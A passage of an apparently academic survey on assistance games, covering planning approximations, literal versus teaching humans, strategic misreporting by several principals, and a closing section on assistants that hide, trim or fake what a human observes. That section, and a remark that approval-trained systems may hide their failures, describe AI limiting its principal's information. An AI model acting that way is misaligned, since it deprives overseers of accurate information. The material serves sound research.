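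The experimenters had told participants which robot expected to be taught, and ten of the 12 had a technical background, so the study is weak evidence about ordinary users. Each task lasted only two steps. Malik and colleagues wanted to try longer tasks but could solve them only approximately, which would have made the comparison unreliable.

The modified update still makes the demanding assumption that the human knows how the robot will respond to each thing she might do, because it calculates her Q-values from the robot's actual plan.

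### Fixing the human in advance

An older shortcut is to specify the human's policy and treat it as part of the environment, as Fern and colleagues did with their hidden-goal assistants. The robot then faces an ordinary POMDP with |Aᴿ| actions, and solving it gives the best response to that one human model. Solving the POMDP is still hard. Fern and Tadepalli showed that choosing the optimal action is PSPACE-complete even for an assistant that only suggests actions for the user to accept or reject.

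A human whose policy is fixed cannot adapt to what the robot believes. Malik and colleagues measured the effect on performance by comparing the optimal policy pair with a literal human and a robot that best responds to her. The literal pair failed to make the right recipe up to half of the time, while the optimal pair always succeeded.

In one example, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot begins with meat whichever dish the human wants. A literal human who wants soup may start with any of the three ingredients, so the robot can't always tell which dish she has in mind. In the optimal solution, she starts with tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn if she were cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that she doesn't want soup.

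A fixed model can also go wrong because the robot's help changes the behaviour it is trying to interpret. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a system that helps a person steer a robotic arm towards an object. Suppose the robot infers that she wants the canteen and moves the arm that way. If it then treats the arm's path as her choice, it will become more confident in its guess and push harder in that direction. The system prevents this by counting only her own inputs as evidence. It still assumes that she steers as though no help were coming, so it may misread her if she pushes against its help or relaxes and lets it take over.

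Another way to simplify the game is to separate learning from acting, as in the office supplies game and in training against a reward model. Once the robot starts acting, it only has to solve an MDP, but it can no longer ask questions or notice that it has made a mistake.

In the earlier example, the robot sees the woman fill the kettle first and gives tea a probability of two thirds. If her taste never changes, seeing her do the same on two more mornings would raise this to eight ninths. If the robot instead stops learning after the first morning, it will make tea every day, even if it sees her pour the tea away, and there is a one in three chance that it will be wrong every time.

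### Planning as though the uncertainty will vanish

*QMDP* is a popular approximation that keeps the robot's belief up to date but greatly simplifies how it plans. For each θ, the robot works out how much every action would be worth if it knew θ, which requires solving only an MDP. It then averages these values using its belief b:

Q(b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) × Q(θ, a).

This amounts to assuming that the robot will learn θ immediately after its next action, whatever that action is.

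For example, suppose the robot thinks tea and coffee are equally likely, and the human is reading the newspaper and giving no clues. Serving the right drink earns a reward of 10, serving the wrong one earns 0, and serving either ends the game. Waiting for a minute reduces the reward by 1. Asking her reduces it by 2, because it takes a minute and interrupts her, but she will answer truthfully. There is no discounting.

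| Action | Value according to QMDP | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Serve tea | 5 | 5 |
| Serve coffee | 5 | 5 |
| Wait | −1 + 10 = 9 | −1 + 8 = 7 |
| Ask | −2 + 10 = 8 | −2 + 10 = 8 |

The robot should ask, but under QMDP it waits because it assumes it will know the answer in a minute anyway. After a minute nothing has changed, so it keeps waiting for as long as she reads. It would serve a drink only if the probability it assigned to her wanting that drink rose above 90%. If the penalty for waiting were 3 instead of 1, the QMDP robot would ask, but only because asking would then carry a smaller penalty than waiting.

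QMDP's highest estimate is 9, but the robot's best choice is worth only 8. Such overestimates are typical because QMDP gives an upper bound on what the planner can achieve, as *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) says that planners of this kind have no incentive to gather information. Their actions may still reduce uncertainty, but *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls this "merely incidental".

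Javdani and colleagues used QMDP for their robotic arm and accepted that the arm would never act to gather information. A person steering an arm provides new evidence at every moment, so the robot rarely needs to ask. They also expected constant questions to frustrate users, and they needed a method fast enough to respond to a joystick. In their user study, people grasped objects faster and with less steering than under a standard system, which predicts a single goal and blends its help with the user's steering according to its confidence in that prediction. But participants tended to prefer the standard system, and mentioned a trade-off between speed and control.

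QMDP is a reasonable choice when the human keeps supplying evidence without being asked. *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) uses it to plan physical nudges for people learning a motor skill. QMDP is a poor choice when the robot must act to get evidence, as in the newspaper example, because it assigns no value to the information gained by asking.

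### Reasoning about each other, up to a point

Another way to reduce computation is to limit how far each player reasons about the other. The planner usually starts with a human who ignores the robot. It then computes a robot's best response to that human, a second human's best response to that robot, and a second robot's best response to the second human. At each step, the other player's policy is already known. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac stop at the second robot, which they prove is enough in games where the human loses no reward by teaching, though not in general.

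Where to stop can matter a great deal. In Milli and Dragan's park example, a robot that expects a literal human sees her take the pavement and puts the chance that the grass is allowed at one in three. A robot that expects their less strict teacher puts it at one in five. Applying the formula again produces a teacher who expects this second robot, and a third robot that expects her puts the chance at one in seven. The next puts it at one in nine, and the chance keeps falling towards zero, although every robot has seen the same person take the same path. If the human reasons less deeply than the robot assumes, it will read too much into her choice, and if she reasons more deeply, it will miss part of what she meant.

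*Iterated best response* finds the human's best response to a fixed robot policy, then the robot's best response to that human policy, and repeats until neither policy changes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their reduction justifies doing this with policies that depend only on the robot's belief. Because the two players share a reward, no step can make the pair worse off. If the number of possible policies is finite, the procedure eventually stops at an equilibrium.

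That equilibrium may not be the best one, because the procedure never changes both policies at once. If it starts with a robot that uses the reversed code for office supplies, the pair will stay with that code. With the original numbers, the pair loses only about one point this way. If the human could make 20 items instead of two, making the wrong ones as a signal would lose more points, and the pair would earn about 73 instead of 83.

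### Learning to cooperate over many rounds

The methods so far require computing the policies from a model of the game before using them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let the two players learn as they play T rounds. In each round, the human sees a preference θ, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not θ, and responds. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees this reward, unlike the robot in CIRL, but it can't tell what another response would have earned.

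*Assistance regret* measures how far the players fall short of the best they could have done with one fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight:

regret = α × (total reward of the best fixed pair) − (total reward earned).

With α = 1, the players have to match the best fixed pair. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, so if the best pair would earn 8,000 over 10,000 rounds, the target is about 5,057. Their algorithms run in polynomial time, and the expected shortfall from this target grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. The average shortfall per round shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that lets the human use a string of actions to tell the assistant its new policy, the total shortfall grows only as √T, and halving the average takes about four times as many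 rounds.

The algorithms have to avoid searching every policy pair, because with three actions each and 20 possible preferences there are about 94 billion. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues treat the assistant's policy as a list of offers, each pairing a human action with the assistant's response. The human, who knows θ, takes the offer that suits her best. Adding an offer to a short list helps at least as much as adding it to a longer list that includes all the same offers. Functions with this property are *submodular*, and efficient algorithms can find a list worth at least 1 − 1/e of the best one.

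No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP = NP, which is widely believed to be false. Suppose the human can make a fixed number of gestures, and the assistant can prepare many different breakfast trays, each of which would please her in only some moods. The assistant can attach only one tray to each gesture, so the best policy uses the trays that together cover the most moods. This is the *maximum coverage* problem, and guaranteeing more than 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage is NP-hard. An efficient learning algorithm with a better guarantee could be used to achieve this, even though each game lasts a single step and its only rewards are 0 and 1.

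The T^(3/4) guarantee is less useful in practice than it sounds, because the bound also depends on the number of actions. With three actions per player, and assuming the hidden constant is 1, the bound stays above the largest possible loss for more than a billion rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, so the true rate could be much better.

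The assistant can use quite general learning algorithms, but the human must simulate a planner that chooses both players' policies and then carry out her half of the result, which a real person is unlikely to do. The planner changes its policies rarely so that the assistant has time to catch up. The guarantee also requires the preferences to be fixed before play begins. If an opponent could choose each preference after watching the players, then in some games with two human actions and three preferences, any learning algorithm would lose at least T/6 over T rounds compared with the best fixed pair, for any T.

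### What each approximation leaves out

| Approximation | What it drops | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| Modified Bellman update | People whose choices don't depend on how the robot plans to respond | The robot misreads someone who can't predict its responses |
| Best response to a fixed human model | The human's reactions to the robot's beliefs and help | The robot misses deliberate hints, or treats the effects of its own help as evidence |
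| Learning first and acting later | Questions and corrections once the robot starts acting | An early mistake about θ becomes permanent |
| QMDP | The value of getting information | The robot waits or guesses when it should ask |
| Truncated levels of reasoning | Reasoning beyond a chosen depth | The robot reads too much or too little into an action |
| Iterated best response | Changes that both players would have to make together | The pair settles on a poor convention |
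| Learning over repeated rounds | Up to 37% of the best fixed pair's reward, and preferences that respond to play | The assistant helps poorly for a long time, or indefinitely if the human doesn't follow her algorithm |

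## What happens when the robot expects a teacher and the human is not teaching?

In the park example, a literal robot that sees a person keep to the pavement still assigns a one-in-three probability to the grass being allowed, while a pragmatic robot assigns zero. Milli and Dragan use this example to ask which robot does worse if it is wrong about whether she is teaching.

If the grass is allowed and she isn't teaching, she still takes the pavement half of the time, and the pragmatic robot then permanently rules out that the grass is allowed. If she is teaching but the robot takes her literally, seeing her on the pavement leaves it unsure whether the grass is forbidden. That doubt is unnecessary, because she keeps to the pavement only when the grass is forbidden, but further evidence can remove it.

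These errors matter only if they change what the robot does. Say the robot has a parcel to deliver. Crossing the grass earns 3 if this is allowed and −1 if it is forbidden, and going round by the pavement earns 0. If the person takes the pavement, the literal robot values crossing at 1/3 × 3 − 2/3 × 1 = 1/3, so it crosses. The pragmatic robot goes round. If she takes the grass, both robots cross. When the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, the average rewards are:

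| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic human | 1 | 1.5 |
| Literal human | 1 | 0.75 |

### A ranking of the four pairs

Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, apart from possible ties, in every game where the players share a reward. Let U(H, R) be the expected reward of a human H with a robot R. H₀ and H₁ are the literal and pedagogic humans, and R₀ and R₁ are the literal and pragmatic robots. The proof takes three lines:

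- U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀), because R₁ is the best response to H₁.
- U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀), because H₁ does at least as well with R₀ as H₀ does.
- U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁), because R₀ is the best response to H₀.

So a robot that takes a teacher literally never does worse than a robot that mistakes a literal human for a teacher. The proof holds even if the human is irrational, in any way, provided that her teaching doesn't make her worse off with a literal robot. The same argument works for any two neighbouring levels of reasoning.

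The ranking gives a designer who is worried about the worst case a reason to choose the literal robot, which earns at least U(H₀, R₀) with either human, while the pragmatic robot may earn only U(H₀, R₁). But the ranking doesn't determine which robot is better on average, because that depends on how much reward each mistake loses compared with using the right robot for the same human. In the parcel game, taking a teacher literally loses 0.5 and expecting a teacher when the human isn't teaching loses 0.25, so the pragmatic robot earns more on average if the chance that the human is teaching is above one in three.

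The proof also assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the human it expects. If real teachers differ from the model, R₁ is no longer a best response to them, and the first inequality can fail.

### What happened with real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested both robots on demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment in *Showing versus Doing*. Ho and colleagues had recruited 60 people and excluded two for missing data. Each of the three colours could be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible reward functions. Each robot began by assigning equal probability to all eight, observed a demonstration, and guessed the most likely one. Milli and Dragan measured how often the guess was right.

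The pragmatic robot's model of teaching came from *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018). The paper found that this model described the Show group, who were teaching, significantly better than a model without teaching did for seven of the eight reward functions, but it was significantly better for only one in the Do group, who were just performing the task.

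According to the theorem, the pragmatic robot with the Show group should have been the most accurate pair. Instead, the literal robot with the Show group came first. The pragmatic robot with the Do group came last, as predicted, and was significantly less accurate than the leading pair. With the Show group, the two robots' accuracy did not differ significantly. The pragmatic robot therefore had no detectable advantage even when people were trying to teach, but the data don't establish that a literal robot learns better from teachers.

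The pragmatic robot had an advantage with simulated humans who followed the teaching model exactly, so the problem had to come from how real people differ from the model. Milli and Dragan suspected that some people in the Show group were acting literally. When they fitted both models to each person, the literal model fit better for 89.7% of the Do group, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of the Show group.

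They then simulated a population in which only 70% of people taught. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. They also tried a model in which each person switches between teaching and acting literally from one step to the next. This model fit the Show group as a whole best when people taught half the time, and a pragmatic robot facing such people was right 97% of the time. But individuals varied widely, and many taught almost always or almost never. When the simulation included this variation, the pragmatic robot's accuracy again fell to 90%.

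This explains only part of the result. Even at 90%, the pragmatic robot would have beaten the literal one, so real teachers must also have departed from the model in other ways, which Milli and Dragan do not identify. When they gave the pragmatic robot the mixed model, which predicted people's actions much better, its guesses did not improve. They also prove that a more predictive model can lead to worse inferences.

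People who expect a teacher don't seem to suffer the loss in performance that the theorem predicts for a robot. The new participants who judged these recordings did slightly better when the experimenters told them that the demonstrator was trying to teach. The experimenters said this whether or not it was true, and Ho and colleagues found no significant evidence that the effect depended on whether the demonstrator had really been teaching. Being told this also raised participants' confidence by 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. The instruction may simply have made people watch more closely.

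### When no action can tell the robot what she wants

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond to Milli and Dragan with a game in which a robot that takes the human literally can leave her with no way to get what she wants. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, and only the human knows which. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places a block, and then the robot places the last one. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

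A literal human who wants the wide shape always places her block at the side. If she wants the tall shape, she is equally likely to place it at the side or on top, because the shape needs both. Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. After it sees her place a block at the side, a literal robot's belief in the wide shape is

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b).

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this limit an *inference ceiling*. In the kettle example, a robot learned more from a single action if it assumed the human was more careful. Here that assumption stops helping, because even a perfectly rational human who wants the tall shape will start at the side half of the time. The same happens whenever every action that is best for one goal is also best for another. If k actions are best for her goal and m are best for the rival goal, including all k, the ceiling is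 mb / (mb + kb′), where b and b′ are the priors on her goal and the rival. If the same actions are best for both goals, the robot learns nothing about which one she has.

The literal robot should place its own block at the side only if its belief in the wide shape is above one half. When b is below one third, the human's one block cannot raise the belief that far. With b = 0.1, placing her block at the side raises it to just 18%, so the robot places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If she places her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds the missing block at the side, so she gets the tall shape either way. If the same choice came up repeatedly, four blocks at the side would raise the robot's belief to 64%, but in this game she can place only one.

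The pragmatic robot expects the human to consider how it will respond, so it expects her to place a block on top if she wants the tall shape and at the side if she wants the wide one. If it assumes she is perfectly rational, a single block at the side makes it certain that she wants the wide shape, however low its prior for that shape was. The robot then places its own block at the side.

This solution relies on delicate reasoning. The pedagogic human in the robot's model is planning for a literal robot. If that literal robot always made its best move, she would get the tall shape either way and have no reason to prefer one action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore let the literal robot make occasional errors. After seeing a block at the side, it is less sure of the tall shape, so it is more likely to err by adding another. This gives her a reason to start at the side if she wants the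 wide shape, and a slight reason to start on top if she wants the tall one.

A perfectly rational human will act on even a slight advantage, but a real person may not. With b = 0.1 and β = 1 for the imagined literal robot, starting on top is worth only 0.2 points more to someone who wants the tall shape. The paper's formulas imply that a block at the side convinces the pragmatic robot only if the robot assumes that the human's β is above about 10. If the imagined robot makes fewer errors, the advantage shrinks, and the human's β must grow exponentially to compensate.

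Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that the pragmatic robot and the pedagogic human form an optimal policy pair, in the limit of perfect rationality, if the game meets two conditions. First, no action can be among the pedagogic human's best for more than one goal. Second, signalling the goal with any of these best actions must leave the pair able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start. Their algorithm checks both conditions and finds the policies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player.

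The conditions are quite restrictive. The human must have at least as many actions as there are goals, so if she could place a block only at the side or on top, three shapes would be too many. The office supplies game fails both conditions, since the woman has three possible demonstrations for infinitely many values of θ, and at θ = 0.49 teaching lowers the reward from her demonstration by 0.02. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave games in which one action must stand for several goals to later work. They checked their results only by computation on the block-building game, so the results don't show whether people would send these signals.

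### How likely must a teacher be?

The rewards that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give for the block-building game also let us compare the reward lost through each robot's mistakes, though neither paper makes this calculation. Suppose that 10% of people want the wide shape, the robot knows this, and the humans are perfectly rational.

| | Literal robot, either human | Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | Pragmatic robot, literal human |
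|---|---|---|---|
| She wants the wide shape (10%) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| She wants the tall shape (90%) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Average reward | 1.8 | 2 | 1.1 |

The 1 in the last column is an average. A literal human who wants the tall shape starts on top half the time, and the pair then earns 2. Otherwise she starts at the side, the pragmatic robot infers that she wants the wide shape, and the pair earns 0.

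If q is the probability that the human is teaching, the pragmatic robot earns 2q + 1.1(1 − q) on average. This exceeds 1.8 only if q is above 7/9, about 78%. The threshold in the parcel game was one third, so whether it is safer to expect a teacher depends on the game.

The threshold also depends on the prior. For b below one third, it is (1 − 3b)/(1 − b), which is 98% if 1% of people want the wide shape, 50% if 20% do, and 14% if 30% do. When b is above one third, the literal robot also responds to a block at the side by placing another, so the two robots behave the same way.

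In Milli and Dragan's analysis, the teaching model was the better fit for 70% of people whom the experimenters had asked to teach. That figure comes from a different task, so it can't be compared directly with 78%. But it suggests that a designer should not assume nearly everyone will teach, especially people who have just met the robot and received no instructions.

A robot doesn't have to assume either that the human is teaching or that she isn't. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues describe an observer who is unsure whether a demonstrator means to communicate, and who infers this together with her goal. If the robot in the block-building game does the same, a block at the side is evidence for the tall shape only to the extent that she may not be teaching. For b = 0.1, the robot should respond with another block at the side only if the probability that she is teaching is above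 the same 78%. The robot then follows whichever of the two policies is better on average, provided its value for q is right.

### Average reward or a way to reach every goal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac defend the pragmatic robot on different grounds. They argue that it responds more to what the human does, even when its model of her is wrong, and so gives her more control over the outcome. They call it corrigible because she can reach any goal whatever the robot believed beforehand. (Whether it would let her switch it off is a separate matter.)

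The block-building game supports this claim, though the explanation is simpler than the one about beliefs. The pragmatic robot places its block at the side whatever the human does. Both shapes need at least one block there, so the human still chooses the shape. If she wants the tall shape and keeps getting the wide one, she only has to notice where the robot's block goes and put her own on top next time, which takes no knowledge of teaching or Bayes' rule. With the literal robot, a human who wants the wide shape can't learn to get it, because neither of her actions produces it.

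The literal robot's higher average with literal humans also depends on an accurate prior. Suppose the robot believes that 10% of people want the wide shape, but the true share is f. With literal humans, the literal robot then earns 2(1 − f) on average, and the pragmatic robot earns 1 + f. If more than a third of people want the wide shape, the pragmatic robot does better even though nobody is teaching. The third line of Milli and Dragan's proof does not cover this case, because a robot with the wrong prior may not be making the best response.

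However, the pragmatic robot doesn't give the human more control in every game. In the park, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden after she takes the pavement once. If she was just going for a walk and the grass is allowed, she can no longer correct it. This problem doesn't arise in the block-building game because the game ends after the robot's move. In a longer task, a robot that becomes certain after one action may be as hard to redirect as one that started with a strong prior. A pragmatic robot that allows for human error would keep some doubt, but in the block-building game it would also need more evidence before building the wide shape.

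For a robot that serves many strangers once each, average reward is a reasonable standard if the designer has good data on what people want. But the average can be 1.8 even if one person in ten never gets the right shape. That is much harder to accept if the same person depends on the robot every day, or if the prior is only a guess. In those cases, a robot that gives her some way to reach each goal seems better, even if its average reward is lower at first, provided she can see what it is doing and can try again.

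### Several people with different goals

In the cases so far, the human may fail to teach, but she has no reason to mislead the robot, because the two share a reward. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, studies a robot that tries to maximize the total reward of several humans, each of whom cares only about her own. Such a *multi-principal assistance game* is not fully cooperative, so a human may do better by misrepresenting what she wants.

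Suppose a robot brews one pot of coffee for two flatmates. It watches each of them make a pot and then uses the average number of spoonfuls. She likes six and he likes four, so if both are honest, they get five. If she demonstrates eight instead, the average rises to the six she wants. He could respond by demonstrating zero, which lowers the average to the four he wants. She would then need to demonstrate 12 to get six again. Soon the robot can learn little from either demonstration about how they like their coffee.

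The same trick works on maximum-entropy IRL if the robot pools everyone's demonstrations to infer a single reward function. Because the method matches average feature totals, one of N people can push the result towards her own ideal by aiming for N times her ideal totals minus the sum of the totals in everyone else's demonstrations. Fickinger and colleagues show that she can compute the best such demonstration in polynomial time, so a designer can't rely on manipulation being too hard to compute.

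A person demonstrating her preferences doesn't always have a reason to exaggerate them. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), a paper from earlier the same year with the same main title, simulated two people demonstrating routes on a small grid with three features. One of them valued the first two features at 0.9 and 1 and didn't care about the third. Her best strategy was to take the route she liked best when the other person valued only the first feature, but she did better by taking a different route when the other person valued only the third.

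Changing how the robot combines demonstrations can't remove the problem in general. Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem about voting that Allan Gibbard published in 1978. They call a method *straightforward* if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. When people care only about what the robot does afterwards, the theorem implies that every straightforward method either allows only two possible outcomes, lets a single person decide, or is a random mixture of such methods.

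Fickinger and colleagues propose making the demonstrations matter to the people who give them. If each flatmate has to drink the pot she makes, demonstrating eight spoonfuls means drinking coffee that is too strong for her. Suppose rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, and she gives her own pot w times as much weight as the robot's. If she misleads the robot in a single choice, she loses at least w from her own pot and gains at most M from the robot's, so honesty is best if w is greater than M.

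A smaller weight can also help. Suppose three people vote on a drink, and one of them values tea at 0.5, coffee at 0.4 and juice at 0.1. The other two vote for coffee and juice. If she votes for tea, the robot picks one of the three drinks at random, which is worth 1/3 to her on average. If she switches to coffee, she gets 0.4. But if she first gets a cup of whatever she votes for, and that cup counts as much as the one the robot serves, voting for tea is worth 0.5 + 0.33 = 0.83 and voting for coffee is worth 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so she votes for tea. Fickinger and colleagues calculate that the first cup reduces the share of possible preferences that can give a voter a reason to switch; the share falls from one third to one ninth.

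This remedy reverses the earlier advice about teaching, because when there are several humans, looking beyond her own turn gives each one a reason to exaggerate. An honest demonstrator in these games does what is best on her own turn, as a literal human would, so a robot that takes her literally will be right.

But a literal demonstration reveals only a person's favourite option. Suppose one person values three drinks at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second drink has the highest total value, 0.8, but neither person will ever choose it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* proves that this missing information can make the robot's losses grow in proportion to the length of the game, even if everyone is honest and perfectly rational. Both papers suggest rewarding a person only for options she hasn't chosen before, so that she chooses her favourite first, then her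 second favourite, and so on. This reveals the order of her preferences, though not how strong they are.

Fickinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Within 24 hours, a group of users had taught it to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues say this would not have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where offensive messages have consequences for the sender. That is plausible but untested, and people whose employer can see what they write may have other reasons to hide their real preferences.

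The same problem arises when developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls a training method strategyproof if no one who labels answers can gain by misreporting her preferences, whatever the other labelers do. A weaker version allows a small gain. A labeler who exaggerates usually suffers no direct consequence, unlike the flatmate who has to drink her own coffee, so Fickinger and colleagues' remedy is hard to apply here.

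## When does an assistant gain by limiting what the human sees?

In the assistance games described so far, the human and the robot both see the whole state of the world, and only θ is private. In practice, an assistant on someone's computer may read log files she never opens, while she knows things that aren't in any file. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the world. They ask whether an assistant (their word for the robot) that fully shares the human's goal would ever have a reason to keep information from her.

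A *partially observable assistance game* adds to the CIRL tuple a set of possible observations for each player, Ωᴴ and Ωᴬ, and a function O that gives the probability of each pair of observations after every step. Each player can act only on its own past observations and actions, except that the human also knows θ. Finding an optimal policy pair is then NEXP-hard in general, as it is for Dec-POMDPs.

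Emmons and colleagues call an assistant's action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but would give the human a more informative signal. An assistant that keeps quiet because informing her would slow down the job is therefore not interfering. One signal is more informative than another if the human could produce the second from the first without knowing the state, for example by crossing out some lines, but could not do the reverse. Many signals can't be ranked this way, such as a weather forecast and a train timetable, which are about different things.

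An assistant that shares the human's reward often has a reason to reveal its own failures. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, software that lets programs use a graphics processor, on a remote machine where logging is off. The installation works half of the time. The human decides whether to run an experiment, which earns 1 if CUDA is there and loses 2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has worked, and gets 0.5 on average. A system trained to win people's approval can instead have an incentive to hide its failures.

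Emmons and colleagues prove that if the human sees everything the assistant sees, some optimal policy pair contains no interfering actions. The proof starts with an optimal pair and replaces each interfering action with the more informative alternative. The human can then garble the new signal to recreate what she would have seen before and act on that, so the pair does just as well. The single-person version is the classic result that having more information never makes the best available decision worse.

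### Hiding options to pass on what the assistant knows

The result changes when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. In one example, she asks her computer which of ten versions of CUDA she can install, and only some of the available versions are compatible with her other software. The assistant knows which are compatible but cannot tell her. It can only remove versions from the list before she sees it. She then picks a version, and she and the assistant each earn 1 if it is available and compatible, and 0 otherwise.

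The assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible actions, one for each set of versions it could remove. Every action except removing nothing is interference, because the full list would tell her more about which versions are available. Yet the assistant's best action is to remove all the incompatible versions. In the formal example, every combination of available and compatible versions is equally likely, as long as at least one version is both. She would then pick a working version about 53% of the time from the full list and every time from the shortened one.

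She needs no prearranged code for this. She can pick something from the list even if she *observes naively*, which Emmons and colleagues define as taking what she sees at face value, as though nobody had interfered with it, and it still works. Every optimal policy pair in this game includes interfering actions.

Whether she has lost information depends on what she knows about the assistant. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can learn from the short list that everything on it will work, which she couldn't learn from the full list. But she no longer knows which incompatible versions are available, so neither list can be produced from the other. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies. A policy interferes *at the policy level* if, at some step, the assistant could switch to another way of acting that has the same effects and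 rewards but gives the human more information, including what she can infer from knowing how the assistant behaves.

They prove that every partially observable assistance game has an optimal policy pair with no interference at this level. Among the optimal policies, the proof selects at each step the one that leaves the human least uncertain about the state. No policy can be more informative than this one, because the human could ignore the extra information, so the more informative policy would also be optimal and the proof would have selected it instead. The selected policy may still contain actions that interfere when taken one at a time. Suppose a thermometer shows a random number below zero when it is cold and above zero when it is warm. An assistant that replaces the number with a good estimate of the temperature destroys the original reading every time, but a human who knows it does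 this learns more about the weather.

The assistant also has no need for interfering actions if it can send her messages, because it can leave the list alone and tell her everything it has observed. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a related model of shutdown by Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), likewise finds that more information or communication never lowers the expected payoff when both players act optimally. These results assume that nobody else is listening. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show that when an attacker hears the same advice, an AI can sometimes help the defender by revealing part of what it knows but not by revealing all of it.

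The first incentive therefore applies mainly to systems that can affect only a list or a display, such as a spam filter or a search ranking. An assistant that can write "this version won't work with your other software" doesn't need to hide the version. But the theorem requires that the channel can carry everything the assistant has seen and that the human can use all of it.

### Faking a choice to find out what she prefers

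The assistant may also need information from the human. In another example by Emmons and colleagues, the human chooses between two machines in a computing cluster. Some machines are built around graphics processors (GPUs), and others around ordinary processors (CPUs) made by AMD or Intel. She has a strong preference between GPU and CPU machines and a weak one between AMD and Intel, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later it must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for her.

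Suppose both machines on offer today are CPU machines, one from each maker. If she picks her favourite, the assistant learns which maker she prefers but not which type of machine, which is what it needs to know. Her choice is worth at most 1 point, while the assistant's later choice is worth 10 if it picks the right type and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant initially considers both types equally likely to be right, showing her the true options yields an average of 1 + 5 = 6 points.

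But the assistant can make one of the two machines look like a GPU machine. If her choice follows her stronger preference, it now reveals which type she wants. She may get a machine from the wrong maker and lose her point, but the assistant's later choice is then certain to earn 10.

A literal human caused a similar problem in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building game, where a block at the side gave the robot little information because it suited both shapes. In the machine example, the assistant avoids this problem by changing the options the human appears to have, so that different preferences lead to different choices. This is also interference at the policy level, unlike removing incompatible versions, because she knows less about the machines even if she knows the assistant's policy.

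The assistant wouldn't need to limit what the human sees if she were willing to use a code. She could pick the first machine to mean "GPU" and the second to mean "CPU", whatever they really were, and the assistant would learn what it needed while showing her a true list. This solution is also optimal, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible because she would have to agree on the code beforehand and sometimes choose a machine she likes less. They prove that in every optimal policy pair for this game, either the human departs from her immediate preference or the assistant interferes with what she sees.

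Letting only the assistant send messages makes no difference here, because the human has the missing information. If both players can send messages, there is again an optimal pair in which she picks what she likes and the assistant shows her the truth. In the cluster example, she would get her favourite machine, the assistant would book the right type, and the pair would earn 11.

The assistant could just ask her, but Emmons and colleagues argue that it may have many decisions to make, and asking about each one would be cumbersome. That is reasonable for small matters, but a fake choice may leave her with the wrong machine. Faking a choice is better than asking only if a question would bother her more than that risk. For a preference as strong and lasting as this one, a single question seems enough.

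### Leaving out detail to prevent mistakes

The third incentive remains even if neither player has private information about the world. It arises when the human makes mistakes.

The human is about to run a command and must choose between two flags, or options. One flag is worth 0, and the other is worth either 7 or 1. Either flag could be the one worth 0, and the four possible cases are equally likely. The assistant can show her the full manual, which gives both values, or a short summary, which names the better flag but not its value. The manual is strictly more informative, so showing the summary is interference.

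A perfectly rational human would choose the better flag with either page and earn 4 on average. Emmons and colleagues instead assume a Boltzmann-rational human with β = 1, who picks the better flag with probability eˣ / (eˣ + 1) when it is worth x and the other is worth 0.

- With the manual, she sees a difference of 7 half of the time and chooses correctly with probability 0.9991. The other half of the time she sees a difference of 1, and the probability is 0.731. Her average reward is ½ × 7 × 0.9991 + ½ × 1 × 0.731 ≈ 3.86.
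- With the summary, she knows only that the better flag is worth 4 on average, so she chooses it with probability 0.982. Her average reward is 4 × 0.982 ≈ 3.93.

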